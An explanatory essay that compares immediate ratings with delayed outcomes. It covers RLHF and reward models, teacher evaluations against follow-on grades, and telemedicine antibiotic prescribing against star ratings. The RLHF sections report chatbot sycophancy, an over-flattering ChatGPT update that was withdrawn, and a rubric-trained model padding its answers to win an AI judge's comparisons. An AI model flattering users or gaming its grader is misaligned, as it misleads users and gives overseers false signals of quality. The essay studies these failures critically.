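# Immediate ratings, delayed consequences and repeated relationships in human professions and in AI training

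## What an immediate rating can and cannot see

An immediate rating is a judgement that someone gives during or just after an interaction, before its consequences are known. Students fill in a form in the last week of a course, diners give a restaurant a star rating, and chatbot users click thumbs up or thumbs down on a reply. Such ratings are plentiful and easy to collect, and they are good enough for many purposes. A student knows whether the lecturer was audible, and a diner knows whether the soup was cold. Other effects take longer to appear. A late signal is evidence about an interaction's real effect that arrives days to years afterwards, such as a grade in the follow-on course, a readmission to hospital or a lawsuit.

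The gap between a rating and what it is meant to measure matters once somebody's pay, promotion or business depends on the rating. The rating then serves as a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what is actually wanted, and there are usually ways to raise a proxy that do nothing for the real goal, or damage it. A lecturer can mark generously, and a doctor can prescribe the antibiotic that the patient came in for. This is usually called *gaming*, though it need not be cynical. A lecturer who drops the hardest topic after poor student ratings may sincerely think the course has improved. According to Goodhart's law, a proxy tends to stop tracking its target once people or systems gain by raising it. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the point in 1975 about monetary policy, where statistical regularities tended to break down when governments tried to use them to set policy.

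Goodhart's law does not predict how far or how quickly a proxy and its target will diverge. That depends partly on what consequences people face besides the rating. Lecturers, doctors and mechanics receive ratings, but some of them also have to deal with their students' exam results, malpractice claims and customers who don't return. Chatbot training has relied much more on ratings alone.

### How a rating becomes training data

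A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that produces text piece by piece. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, then train it further so that its replies suit the people who use it. The best-known method for this further training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, so developers collect people's comparisons of answers.

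In the standard set-up, a rater reads a prompt and two replies and marks the better one. An early Anthropic interface offered an eight-point scale, from strong preference for one reply to strong preference for the other, with no option for a tie. Lambert notes that the developers still reduced each answer to a win or a loss before training on it. In a long conversation, the rater normally judges only the last reply. Ordinary users also supply some of the data, by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down or by choosing between two replies shown side by side. Some companies train on those clicks, and others use them only to compare models.

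A rater who marks a reply "better" is only comparing it with the other reply on the screen, and both may be wrong. Raters also tend to prefer longer replies, certain kinds of formatting, and replies that agree with them. This preference for agreement contributes to *sycophancy*, which is telling users what pleases them rather than what is true or useful.

Paid workers produce most of the preference data for the popular models, and they rate replies without acting on them. A contractor who picks the better of two recipes, for example, doesn't cook either one. Lambert mentions an open question, prompted by the AI researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the replies. Having someone else judge them may reduce flattery, since that person has no stake in being agreed with. But it also takes the judgement away from the only person who might later have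 found out whether the advice worked.

From the comparisons developers fit a *reward model*, a second model that gives any reply a single number. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of reply $y$ to prompt $x$. The usual assumption is that the difference between two scores fixes the chance that a rater prefers one reply to the other:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

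A two-point lead corresponds to a chance of about 88 percent, and equal scores to 50 percent. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until these predicted chances match the raters' recorded choices as closely as possible.

In the last step the developers train the chatbot itself to produce replies that score well. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective, which in simplified notation reads:

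$$J(\pi) = \operatorname*{mean}_{x,\,y}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \cdot \operatorname*{mean}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, and the developers adjust it to make $J$ as large as possible. The first term is the average score of the model's replies $y$ to a collection of prompts $x$. The second term is a penalty, in which KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution of replies has moved from that of the starting model $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that distance counts. Without the penalty, the model may drift towards odd replies that score well because of errors in the reward model.

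This formula averages only over prompts and replies. It has no term for what the user did with the reply, whether it worked, or whether the same user came back a week later with a complaint. In reinforcement learning generally, training can add up rewards over a long series of steps, so that a late result can reinforce an early action. Here the whole episode is one prompt and one reply, so the *horizon*, which is how far into the future training counts rewards, is the end of the reply. The penalty does not extend the horizon, because it is the same for a given amount of drift whether the drift helps or hurts users.

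A rater who recognises a dangerous drug dose will mark the reply down without waiting for anyone to fall ill. An immediate rating can therefore reflect foreseeable harm, but not anything that only later events reveal. Developers also read complaints and change course, as OpenAI did when it withdrew an over-flattering ChatGPT update in April 2025. People made that correction outside the training formula, after the update had been trained.

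### What users find out afterwards

How much an immediate rating misses depends on the task. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that comparing replies works well where a person can judge on the spot whether the answer followed the instructions, explained the point clearly or produced working code. They would keep immediate preference as the objective for summarising, coding and looking things up, but they object to it for advice about relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals. In their example, a user keeps asking for reassurance about somebody's ambiguous romantic signals. The reply "They're probably just busy" is comforting and may well be true, but several weeks of such replies can help the user avoid looking honestly at the situation, even though no single reply gets a bad rating.

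According to Anderson and colleagues, training on the later result is hard because somebody has to follow up with the user and because of *credit assignment*, the problem of working out which earlier action caused a later result. If a user regrets a decision in March, any of forty replies in February may have contributed, or none. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to one reply and arrives within seconds, so training tends to rely on it. Anderson and colleagues also take seriously the objection that following up with people is noisy and invites surveillance, and they ask only for voluntary follow-ups that collect little data. The mechanism they describe is plausible, but their position paper does not measure how often immediate and later judgements differ.

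Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, tried to measure this directly. They built a browser extension that asked people to rate a chatbot conversation soon after it happened, if it was about one of nine topics such as shopping, travel or homework. When an email on a similar matter later appeared in the user's Gmail, the extension showed the conversation again and asked for a second rating. Eight people used it for two weeks. Of 182 recorded conversations, 71 received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart.

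Trust changed in 40 of the 71 pairs, falling in 32 of those. Accuracy ratings fell in 20 of the 23 cases where they changed, and clarity ratings fell in all 29. One participant relied on ChatGPT to tell colleagues about a workplace policy with complete confidence, then learned from one of them that the policy no longer existed. At the time of rating, ChatGPT's reply would have looked the same as a correct one.

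The study is small, and its results are weak evidence. Of the five dimensions tested, only trust changed significantly (p = 0.045), and one such result in five could easily be chance. Homework made up 69 percent of the recorded conversations. A matching email does not prove that the user acted on the advice or that anything came of it. Asking the second question may itself have changed some ratings, since one participant said that the repeated surveys had made her more alert to the chatbot's habit of affirming her. Still, about four in five of the changed ratings across all five dimensions became less favorable to the reply, as we would expect if first impressions are too favorable. Relevance, the dimension that people revised most often, was more mixed, rising in 18 of 54 cases.

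### Automatic checks and AI graders

By 2026, much of the training after the first round no longer uses people's ratings as its reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compares RLHF with two alternatives. In training on *verifiable rewards*, mostly for mathematics and code, a program checks the answer, for instance against a known solution. In training on *rubrics*, another language model grades the reply against a list of explicit criteria and combines the verdicts into one score.

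The report on *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a Chinese model, shows how far the shift can go. Its developers use rule-based checks and test cases wherever a task allows them. For everything else, they replaced the conventional reward model, fitted to extensive human ratings, with the model being trained, which also acts as the grader using rubrics and a small set of human annotations. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) keeps more of the older method. Rule-based checkers handle logic, code and instruction-following, and an AI judge marks each criterion for a research report as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. Where no check exists, a reward model trained on pairs of preferred and rejected replies still supplies the score.

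Developers now train models only partly on people's approval, so a contrast between professionals who face consequences and chatbots trained on approval is incomplete. Outsiders cannot say how large a part approval plays, because the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models is unknown, according to Lambert, and no openly released model has come with its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

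An AI grader, like a human rater, scores a reply before anyone has used it, and its scores are also subject to Goodhart's law. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), an AI judge comparing answers to research questions picked those of a rubric-trained model in 262 of 300 pairs. But the training had also padded the answers. The winning answers passed a redundancy check at most 1 percent of the time, compared with 35 to 42 percent for the same model before that training. A program that runs code and reports whether it works provides evidence closer to an outcome than to an opinion, though it has difficulties of its own.

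### When a late signal restrains gaming

Late evidence of harm restrains people only if the harm becomes visible, somebody traces it to the person who caused it, and that person suffers some consequence. If a garage replaces a brake disc that had years of life left, the new disc works perfectly and the customer never learns that the job was needless. If the garage fits the disc badly, the fault shows, but perhaps only after two other garages have worked on the car, which makes it hard to tell who caused it. A driver who was passing through on holiday may know which garage is to blame but have no practical way to hold it responsible.

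These conditions fit into one inequality. Gaming pays when

$$g > d \times q \times L$$

where $g$ is today's gain from gaming, $q$ the chance that the harm is both seen and traced, $L$ the loss that then falls on the person responsible, and $d$ a discount between 0 and 1 for delay, since a loss next year weighs less than the same loss today. The economist Gary Becker reasoned about crime in much the same way in 1968, setting the offender's gain against the chance and size of the punishment.

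Suppose gaming brings a gain of 10, exposure brings a loss of 100, and the discount $d$ is 0.9. If the chance of exposure is 0.05, the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so gaming is worthwhile. At a chance of 0.3, the expected loss is 27, and gaming is no longer worthwhile. The threshold is a chance of about 0.11, so even rather poor detection can be enough to deter gaming when the loss is ten times the gain. Delay weakens this deterrent. If 0.9 is the discount for each year of waiting and the harm takes eleven years to surface, $d$ falls to about 0.31. The expected loss at a chance of 0.3 is then 9.4, which makes gaming worthwhile again.

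This arithmetic matters even if nobody does it, because garages that misjudge it lose customers and some close. Training similarly shapes a model by making replies that score well more likely. When the score comes from single ratings, $g$ is the extra reward for a pleasing reply, and the right-hand side of the formula is zero because later losses aren't counted. Any gain is then enough for training to favor the pleasing reply, provided it covers the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and that penalty is no larger for a harmful reply than for a harmless one.

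A *repeated relationship* is a series of dealings between the same two parties, each of whom can act on what happened before. It is easy to confuse with a late signal, but either can exist without the other. A patient who never sees the surgeon again can still sue, and a customer can take a car to the same friendly garage for twenty years without finding out that half the repairs were unnecessary.

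When the two coincide, the relationship can strengthen the restraint. A regular customer is still around when the brakes fail and remembers who fitted them, which raises $q$, and can take years of future business elsewhere, which raises $L$. But the prospect of that business also gives the garage a new reason to please the customer. Suppose, in the invented example, that keeping the customer happy today also secures return visits worth 20. The gain from gaming rises from 10 to 30, which exceeds the expected cost of 27, so the garage profits from gaming even though the chance of exposure is still 0.3.

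## University teachers: student ratings and grades in the next course

Universities collect immediate ratings from students on a large scale. They also have a delayed measure of teaching, which is the grades the same students earn in the next course. For example, Calculus II follows Calculus I, and much of engineering depends on both. If a Calculus I teacher pleased the class without teaching it much, the students should do worse a few months later in Calculus II with a different teacher.

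According to *Teaching at Scale* (2025), universities commonly use end-of-course student questionnaires when deciding on promotions and teaching awards, and Texas law requires most public institutions to run them for undergraduate classroom courses and publish the results. Students' grades in later courses could help distinguish good teaching from gaming of the ratings, but at most universities students choose their teachers, so a popular teacher may attract stronger students. Many teachers also set and mark their own exams.

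### Calculus at the Air Force Academy

*Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) avoids both problems by using the records of 10,534 students who attended the US Air Force Academy between 2000 and 2007. The registrar's algorithm spread women and recruited athletes evenly across classes of about 20 and otherwise placed students at random, so students did not choose their teachers for compulsory courses. Everyone teaching a course followed the same syllabus and gave the same exam. Mathematics teachers also divided the marking by question, each grading the same question for every student, so a lenient marker could not favor their own class. Calculus I teachers set no quizzes or assignments of their own. Every student, including those heading for humanities degrees, then had to take Calculus II and a series of science and engineering courses that built on it.

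Carrell and West estimated each Calculus I teacher's *value added*, which is how far the teacher's students score above or below what their backgrounds and earlier test results would predict with an average teacher. They did this twice, once from scores in Calculus I and once from the same students' scores in the compulsory follow-on courses.

Both effects were small. A teacher one standard deviation better than average raised Calculus I scores by about 5 percent of a standard deviation, which is less than half a point on a 100-point scale. The effect on follow-on courses was about the same size. To see whether the same teachers did well on both measures, Carrell and West split follow-on value added into two parts:

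$$\lambda_2 = \rho\,\lambda_1 + \varphi$$

Here $\lambda_1$ is a teacher's value added in Calculus I and $\lambda_2$ the same teacher's value added in the later courses. The share of the first that persists is $\rho$, and $\varphi$ is anything else the teacher contributed that the Calculus I exam missed, such as a firmer grasp of the concepts. If $\rho$ were 1, students would carry their whole advantage into the later courses, and if it were 0, none of it. Since $\varphi$ is by definition uncorrelated with $\lambda_1$, dividing the covariance of the two value-added measures by the variance of the first gives $\rho$:

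$$\rho = \frac{-0.0004}{0.0028} \approx -0.14$$

The estimated covariance between teachers' effects on current and later scores is slightly negative but not statistically distinguishable from zero (95 percent interval −0.0051 to 0.0043). Teachers who raised current scores may therefore have lowered later scores, had no effect on them or raised them by a smaller amount.

Carrell and West ranked the calculus teachers by how effective students said they had been, and by their value added in the current course and in follow-on courses. The ranking by student ratings had a correlation of 0.36 with the value-added ranking for the current course and −0.31 with the one for follow-on courses. The teacher who ranked last on value added in follow-on courses ranked sixth on ratings. Answers to five other questions on the form also correlated positively with value added in the current course and negatively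 with value added in follow-on courses. Of the six negative correlations, three were statistically significant at the 5 percent level and the other three only at the 10 percent level.

These rankings need some caution because they use estimates for individual teachers, each with its own error. They give a correlation of −0.68 between the two kinds of value added, while the variances and covariance that Carrell and West report imply a correlation of only about −0.15. The correlations with ratings use the same teacher estimates. The calculus result also may not carry over to other subjects. In the 2008 working paper, Carrell and West reported that teachers' effects varied a good deal by subject. They described ratings across all subjects as "poor predictors" of follow-on achievement, which is a weaker claim than that popular teachers harm students' later achievement.

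Carrell and West could only speculate about the cause. Students of teachers with more than three years' experience did worse in Calculus I and better afterwards. All the teachers saw the exam in advance, so newer ones may have taught closely to it while experienced ones taught more broadly. Another possibility is that students who got a disappointing grade worked harder later to repair their average. In that case later grades would be misleading, because a poor teacher would get credit for the students' effort to recover.

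### Why a good teacher might get a poor rating

Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2011), in *Evaluating students’ evaluations of professors*, made a similar comparison at Bocconi University in Milan, a more typical university setting than a military academy. They followed about 1,200 students who entered in 1998. The university randomly assigned these students to classes for each compulsory course, and every class in a degree program sat the same exam. Teachers usually marked their own students, with a coordinator checking for large discrepancies. Students filled in the questionnaires before the exam, so they could not be rewarding a teacher for a grade already received.

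Teachers whose students did better in later courses got lower ratings, while teachers whose students did better in the current exam got higher ones. The negative link was weak, accounting for about 1 percent of the variation in overall ratings that remained after allowing for class make-up and teacher characteristics, compared with about 9 percent for the effect on current grades. It was also only borderline significant, at the 5 percent level in the main analysis and the 10 percent level in Braga and colleagues' robustness check.

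In the working paper, the average gap between the best and worst teacher of a course was 0.43 of a standard deviation in later grades. Chance probably accounts for a good deal of that gap, because the extremes of noisy estimates lie further apart than the true values. *Measuring Instructor Effectiveness in Higher Education* (De Vlieger, Jacob and Stange, 2019) cites the published version of the Bocconi study for a standard deviation of roughly 0.05 in teacher effects, about the same as at the Air Force Academy.

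The Bocconi study also offers a theory of why students would mark down a teacher who helps them. Suppose teachers divide their time between real teaching, which pays off only if students work at it, and drilling for the exam, which gives everyone much the same grade for little effort. A student's satisfaction is then

$$U = \mu\,h(e) + (1-\mu)\,\bar{x} - \frac{e^2}{2\eta}$$

where $\mu$ is the share of real teaching, $e$ the student's effort, $h(e)$ the grade that this effort earns under real teaching and $\bar{x}$ the grade that drilling delivers. The last term is the cost of effort, which is lower for abler students because their $\eta$ is higher. The student picks the effort that makes $U$ as large as possible, and a small increase in real teaching then changes satisfaction by

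$$\frac{dU}{d\mu} = h(e^*) - \bar{x}$$

where $e^*$ is the chosen effort. Suppose drilling would get everybody 25 out of 30. A strong student who would earn 28 under real teaching is happier with more of it, and a weaker student who would earn 22 is less happy. Neither of them counts what they will be able to do next year. If students rate a course by the satisfaction they got from it, a class made up mostly of the second kind will give the better teacher the worse rating.

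The theory predicts that the conflict shrinks in classes with strong students. In classes where more than a quarter of the students had top entry-test scores, the negative link between ratings and later results was about a fifth of its overall size. However, only 115 classes met that condition, and the estimate was too imprecise to show that the difference was real. In the 2014 published version, Braga and colleagues added evidence that ratings varied with the weather. Teachers can't control the weather, but it may well affect how pleasant a class feels, which fits the idea that students rate their experience.

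Students may also be poor judges of their own progress. *Evaluating Methods for Evaluating Instruction*, which also measured learning by grades in later courses, found that ratings were unrelated to learning after controlling for current grades. It also found evidence that students did not know how much they had learned. If so, asking for more honest ratings would not help much, because students lack the information to rate accurately at the end of a course.

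### Good teaching and lenient marking

A high grade can mean that a student learned a lot or that the teacher marked leniently, and the two may have different effects later. Insler, McQuoid and colleagues (2021) separated them in *Fear and Loathing in the Classroom*, using grades from the US Naval Academy from 1997 to 2017. In calculus, chemistry and physics, a coordinator wrote a common final exam and a committee marked it. The exam typically counted for about 30 percent of the course grade, and the teacher had some control over the rest. A teacher whose students did well on the exam had presumably taught them something, while one whose students got high course grades without correspondingly high exam scores was probably lenient.

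Teachers who raised scores on common exams also raised their students' grades in the next course. A teacher one standard deviation above average raised them by about 0.03 of a grade point on a four-point scale. This conflicts with the stronger reading of the Air Force result, that raising current scores lowers later ones. Lenient markers lowered the next grade by about 0.06 of a point. Insler and colleagues suggest that easy grades mislead students about how much work a subject takes. They found a larger effect in history and political science, where less of the content carries over from one course to the next, and they take this as a sign that lenient marking harms study habits more than knowledge.

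The estimated harm from lenient marking is probably too high. It comes from comparing students who got the same grade in the first course, and a B from a lenient teacher tends to reflect less knowledge than a B from a strict one. This comparison would make lenient teachers look harmful even if their marking had no effect. When Insler and colleagues left out first-course grades and other student characteristics, the estimated harm fell to about 0.02 of a point but remained statistically significant. Students had been placed in classes more or less at random, so this simpler comparison is arguably more reliable.

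Insler and colleagues measured students' opinions using RateMyProfessors, a public website where students review their teachers, which had profiles for 321 of the 686 teachers. Students of highly rated teachers did slightly worse in the next course. But highly rated teachers also tended to be easier, and among teachers whom students considered equally difficult, students of the better-rated ones tended to do better later. This suggests that students can recognise good teaching, but that their ratings also reflect how little work the course demanded. The reviews are voluntary, and this analysis also compares students with the same first-course grade, so the same caution applies.

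The results of larger studies at less selective universities differ further from Carrell and West's. De Vlieger and colleagues examined two consecutive algebra courses at the University of Phoenix, a large for-profit university, with nearly 340,000 students and over 2,200 teachers. Teachers who raised their students' grades in the first course also tended to raise those students' grades in the second, with a correlation of about 0.6. Teachers' ratings had little relationship, positive or negative, with students' later performance, and Education Next's *Measuring Up*, a plain-language account of the study, describes the link as not statistically significant. Only 37 percent of students had filled in the rating form.

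Phoenix teachers also often had something close to a repeated relationship with their students. In classroom sections, 81 percent of students had the same teacher for both courses, so a teacher who skimped on the first course would have to deal with the consequences in the second. This might encourage teachers to prepare students better, but it might equally mean that generous markers gave the same students high grades twice. Where no students kept the same teacher, the correlation for grades fell from 0.66 to 0.14, while the correlation for exam scores fell from 0.60 to 0.55. Much of the apparent consistency in grades therefore seems to have come from teachers marking the same students in the same way again. The study cannot show whether the prospect of seeing those students again improved anyone's teaching.

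*Instructor Value-Added in Post-Secondary Education* (Warnick, Light and Yim, 2025) is the most recent large test. Because most universities do not assign students at random, the researchers compared students who had taken similar courses before but now had different teachers. At Purdue University, where a policy had made part of the assignment random, this method ranked teachers much as the random assignment did, with a correlation of 0.83. The researchers then applied the method to 33 public universities in Texas. For one of these, Texas Tech, they added student ratings from 2006 to 2023.

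At Texas Tech, teachers whose ratings were one standard deviation higher had value added about 0.1 of a standard deviation higher, measured by students' average grades in the following semester. Ratings had no detectable link with students' earnings six years after they started college. They were more strongly linked to how generously the teacher graded, although Warnick and colleagues did not adjust that measure for differences between the students. The study is not a strict replication of the Air Force study, because Texas students largely choose their next courses and can avoid ones they expect to find hard. Still, the relationship between ratings and later results is weak at every university studied, and is positive at some and negative at others. There is much stronger evidence that ratings predict little about later learning than that high ratings predict worse learning.

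### Did later grades affect anyone's career?

These studies look back and compare immediate ratings with later results. The later results could have restrained teachers only if someone at the university had looked at them and acted on them, and there is little sign that anyone did.

At Phoenix, an evaluator typically observed each teacher every year, and analysts tracked how quickly teachers answered questions and whether their grades were suspiciously high or low. Student complaints could trigger a further review, and a teacher who did not improve after a warning got no more courses. The main measure of effectiveness was the end-of-course rating, and De Vlieger and colleagues do not list grades in the next course among the checks. Pay depended mostly on time since hiring and was largely unrelated to measured effectiveness. At the Naval Academy, civilian teachers came up for tenure under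 guidelines like those of similar colleges, and Insler and colleagues describe no role for follow-on grades. They note that lenient teachers leave a burden for the colleagues who teach the next course. Those colleagues may complain, but the study has no evidence that this changed anyone's marking.

The most direct test comes from Texas Tech, where Warnick and colleagues looked at which teachers without long-term contracts were still teaching a year later. A teacher one standard deviation higher on ratings was 4 percentage points more likely to be kept on, and the chance dropped sharply for the lowest-rated 5 percent. Value added, measured by later grades or earnings, did not significantly predict who stayed. In the previous section's inequality, the loss $L$ from poor later results was close to zero, so it made little difference that the university could have found those results in its own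 records. None of the studies describes a university that used follow-on grades to set pay or decide promotions.

Universities could calculate such a measure. *Assessing Instructor Effectiveness Based on Future Student Performance* sets out a method that uses students' grades in future courses, partly because teachers usually set the exams and grades in their own. Judging individual teachers this way would be harder, because whole classes do better or worse for reasons unrelated to the teacher, such as which students are in them. In Carrell and West's data, this luck had a standard deviation of about 0.16 in the follow-on courses. Averaged over seven classes, roughly the number a typical teacher in the data taught, it is still about 0.06, which is more than the real spread of 0.05 between teachers. Bonuses based on those figures would therefore depend largely on luck. The larger differences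 at Phoenix would be easier to detect.

Warnick and colleagues estimate that Texas Tech could raise its students' later earnings by about 2.7 percent if it chose which teachers to keep by their value added to earnings instead of their ratings, but they consider that policy impractical because the earnings data take years to arrive. Next-semester grades arrive sooner, but teachers would have a reason to inflate them if jobs depended on them. A Phoenix teacher who taught both algebra courses, for example, could raise the score by grading the second one leniently.

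Braga and colleagues suggest asking students for their opinions later, once they have had a chance to use what they learned, though they concede that memories fade and that some students might take revenge for a low grade. They also propose that teachers should not mark their own students. Bocconi's statistics teachers already swapped exam papers at random, and average grades rose substantially in the one year they stopped. This is only an anecdote, but swapping papers removes much of teachers' opportunity to get good ratings by marking leniently, and it doesn't require waiting for the next course.

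## Antibiotics from a doctor seen once and from a regular doctor

Virtual-only telemedicine companies connect patients by phone or video with whichever doctor is free. The patient and doctor have usually never met, the visit lasts about ten minutes, and the patient rates the doctor in the app right afterwards. Many people use chatbots in a similar way. Patients also take the same complaints to practices they have used for years, so researchers can compare doctors who see a patient once with doctors who expect to see the patient again.

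Most of these comparisons concern colds, coughs, sore throats, earaches and other acute respiratory infections. Viruses cause most of these infections, and antibiotics don't work against viruses. Antibiotics can cause diarrhea and allergic reactions, and overuse promotes resistant bacteria that may harm somebody else years later. A needless prescription is a good example of gaming, whatever the doctor's motives, because it pleases the patient now and nobody is likely to trace the later harm to one doctor. Guidelines set out which diagnoses warrant antibiotics, so researchers can estimate how often doctors prescribe them needlessly.

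### Star ratings and prescriptions

Kathryn Martinez and colleagues at the Cleveland Clinic examined 8,437 visits for respiratory infections to a national telemedicine service between 2013 and 2016. Doctors prescribed antibiotics in 66 percent of these visits. According to Advisory Board's *Give me antibiotics—or else* (2018), 90 percent of patients who received an antibiotic gave the doctor five stars, compared with 86 percent of those who received another drug and 72 percent of those who received nothing. Most of the difference was therefore between getting a prescription and getting none.

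Prescribing rates for individual doctors ranged from 19 to 90 percent, and doctors who prescribed more antibiotics had higher average ratings, with a correlation of 0.41. NEJM's *Outpatient Antibiotic Prescribing Boosts Patient Satisfaction Scores* (2018) quotes the study's finding that doctors in the top quarter for satisfaction all prescribed antibiotics at least half the time. Doctors who prescribe more may differ in other ways that patients like, so the correlation doesn't prove that the antibiotics caused the higher ratings. But the article also mentions an earlier trial of immediate, delayed and no antibiotics, in which patients who got them immediately were more likely to be very satisfied, even though they recovered no better.

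Parents seem to react the same way. CIDRAP's *Telemedicine study raises stewardship concerns* (2019) reports that doctors who prescribed antibiotics for children were more than three times as likely to get five stars. This is presumably an odds ratio, since a doctor who gets five stars from most patients cannot triple that share.

The effect was much smaller at Included Health, a telemedicine company that trains its doctors to limit antibiotics and to explain to patients why they don't need them. Kambam, Salehian and colleagues (2024), in *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice*, studied 47,695 rated visits by adults with colds or bronchitis, for which antibiotics are not recommended. Only 14.8 percent of patients received an antibiotic, and over 95 percent of visits earned five stars. Patients gave five stars to 97.7 percent of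 visits when they received an antibiotic, 95.6 percent when they received another drug and 92.4 percent when they received no drug. After adjustment for diagnosis, length of visit and other differences, the odds of five stars were still 2.56 times as high with an antibiotic.

Kambam and colleagues question whether such small differences matter. Their counts give an average rating of 4.97 stars with an antibiotic, 4.93 with another drug and 4.83 with no prescription. Martinez and colleagues thought that patients choosing a doctor might notice the difference between 4.7 and 4.9, so a doctor who never prescribed anything could lose some business. A doctor who prescribed cough medicine or a nasal spray instead of an antibiotic would lose almost none. It is debatable whether giving a spray mainly to satisfy the patient is a mild form of gaming the ratings, but it does not promote antibiotic resistance.

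The low prescribing rate at Included Health may partly reflect which visits the study counted. A doctor who wanted to justify an antibiotic could have recorded sinusitis instead of a cold, which would have removed the visit from the data. Children's National's *Interventions stem antibiotic prescribing rates in telemedicine* describes a trial that offers better evidence that a company can change its doctors' behavior. Prescribing for bronchitis fell from about 47 to 35 percent among telemedicine doctors who received only education about antibiotics, and from about 64 to 32 percent among those who also received feedback on their own prescribing. The second group started higher, so the feedback may not account for all of the extra improvement. Both groups cut their prescribing substantially even though the doctors had no lasting relationship with their patients.

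### Virtual-only companies and regular practices

Kristin Ray and colleagues found the largest gap between settings in a 2019 study of children, described in CIDRAP's *Study finds high rate of antibiotic prescribing in kids' telemedicine visits*. They used insurance claims from 2015 and 2016 and matched visits on age, region, diagnosis and other characteristics. Doctors prescribed antibiotics in 52 percent of 4,604 virtual-only visits, 42 percent of 38,408 urgent-care visits and 31 percent of 485,201 primary-care visits. For infections the doctors had diagnosed as viral, the rates were 56, 34 and 20 percent.

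Urgent-care doctors are usually strangers too, but they can look in a child's ear. The 10-point difference between virtual and urgent care might therefore come from the missing physical examination. The missing relationship might contribute to the 11-point difference between urgent and primary care, but that difference can't be attributed to the relationship alone, because urgent-care centers and regular practices also differ in who works there and which families come.

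Wittman, Hoberman and colleagues (2024), in *Antibiotic Receipt for Pediatric Telemedicine Visits With Primary Care vs Direct-to-Consumer Vendors*, removed one of these differences by comparing only telemedicine visits. Using claims from 2022, they matched 14,202 remote visits to primary-care practices with 14,627 visits to virtual-only companies. The children in the two groups had the same mix of ages, sexes, states, chronic conditions and urban or rural homes. Children received antibiotics after 28.9 percent of the visits to practices and 37.2 percent of the visits to companies.

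The practices' patients also needed less further care, which suggests that the lower prescribing rate did not come from missing bacterial infections. Within two days, 5.0 percent had another visit for a respiratory infection, compared with 8.0 percent after a virtual-only visit. Over the rest of the two weeks, the figures were 8.2 and 9.6 percent. Most of the early return visits in both groups were in person at a primary-care practice, so a virtual-only doctor would often have had no routine way to learn that the child was still ill.

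In *Primary Care Telemedicine vs In-Person Antibiotic Prescribing for Pediatric Respiratory Tract Infections*, Ray, Wittman and colleagues (2026) found that doctors in regular practices prescribed antibiotics less often in telemedicine visits than in person. In the 2023 records of 694 practices, the rates were 34.6 percent for telemedicine and 46.8 percent for visits in person. This suggests that seeing a child on a screen does not by itself push a doctor towards antibiotics, at least when the practice can ask the family to come in.

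The size of that difference is uncertain. Only 11,482 of the roughly 450,000 visits took place remotely, and two-thirds of those were in the western United States, compared with 16 percent of in-person visits. Ray and colleagues corrected for this by counting some visits more heavily so that the two groups resembled each other. Their main method gave a difference of 12 points, with a 95 percent interval from 5 to 19, and another method gave nearly 18. Figures for individual diagnoses varied even more between analyses. *Antibiotic receipt during primary care telemedicine versus in person visits* (2023), an earlier analysis of what appear to be the same visits, reported sinusitis in 3.6 percent of telemedicine patients, compared with 14.7 percent in the 2026 analysis.

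After weighting, 14.5 percent of telemedicine patients returned to the practice within two weeks, compared with 8.6 percent of those seen in person. The difference just missed statistical significance, and Ray and colleagues treat it as no increase. But its confidence interval runs from about zero to 12 percentage points, so a substantial increase is quite possible. Later antibiotic prescriptions were no more common after telemedicine visits, which is better evidence than the return rate that doctors had not missed many bacterial infections.

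### Other explanations for the gap

Wittman and colleagues classed a billing code as a regular practice if fewer than half of its visits were remote. They did not require the child to have been there before or to see a familiar doctor, so they did not measure relationships. Regular practices differ from virtual-only companies in several other ways, any of which could explain some or all of the 8 points.

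Access to records is one of them. A small study reported by Fromson, in *Hospital-affiliated doctors prescribe fewer antibiotics through telehealth than third-party physicians*, compared two groups of doctors who staffed the same on-demand service for employees of an academic health system. An outside contractor's doctors prescribed antibiotics in 37 percent of visits for respiratory infections, and the health system's own emergency doctors did so in 18 percent, a difference of about 15 percentage points after adjustment. Emergency doctors aren't anybody's regular doctor, so a personal relationship is unlikely to explain the difference. Kathleen Li, who led the study, suggests that the contractor's doctors may have prescribed antibiotics out of caution because they could not see the patient's records. The two groups also came from different specialties, and the study covered only about 250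 visits. Still, the gap between these two groups, both near-strangers to their patients, was larger than the gap Wittman and colleagues found between practices and companies.

Within regular practices, Wittman and colleagues found that 13.6 percent of pediatricians' telemedicine visits departed from the guidelines, compared with 25.4 percent of family doctors' visits. The claims did not show the specialties of the virtual-only doctors. If fewer of them were pediatricians, training alone could produce a difference between them and doctors in regular practices. The virtual-only doctors' employers may also reward them for seeing more patients, and a companion study by Martinez and colleagues found that prescribing an antibiotic saved about 20 seconds per appointment.

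The lack of a physical examination should matter most for illnesses that a doctor has to see or test for. Suzuki, Marra and colleagues (2021), in *Outpatient antibiotic prescribing for common infections via telemedicine versus face-to-face visits*, reviewed 23 studies and found that telemedicine raised the odds of an antibiotic by about a quarter for ear infections and about a sixth for sore throats. It made no clear difference for sinusitis, which doctors diagnose mostly from the patient's account. In two of the studies, doctors ordered a strep test in about 70 percent of face-to-face visits for sore throats and 1 to 4 percent of remote ones. The examination can't directly explain Wittman and colleagues' result, since both groups worked remotely. But a regular practice, unlike a virtual-only company, can ask a family with a doubtful case to come in that afternoon.

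Parents who want an antibiotic quickly may also prefer a company that promises a doctor within minutes, and practices may steer some children towards an in-person visit. Matching on age and state does not correct for either of these differences.

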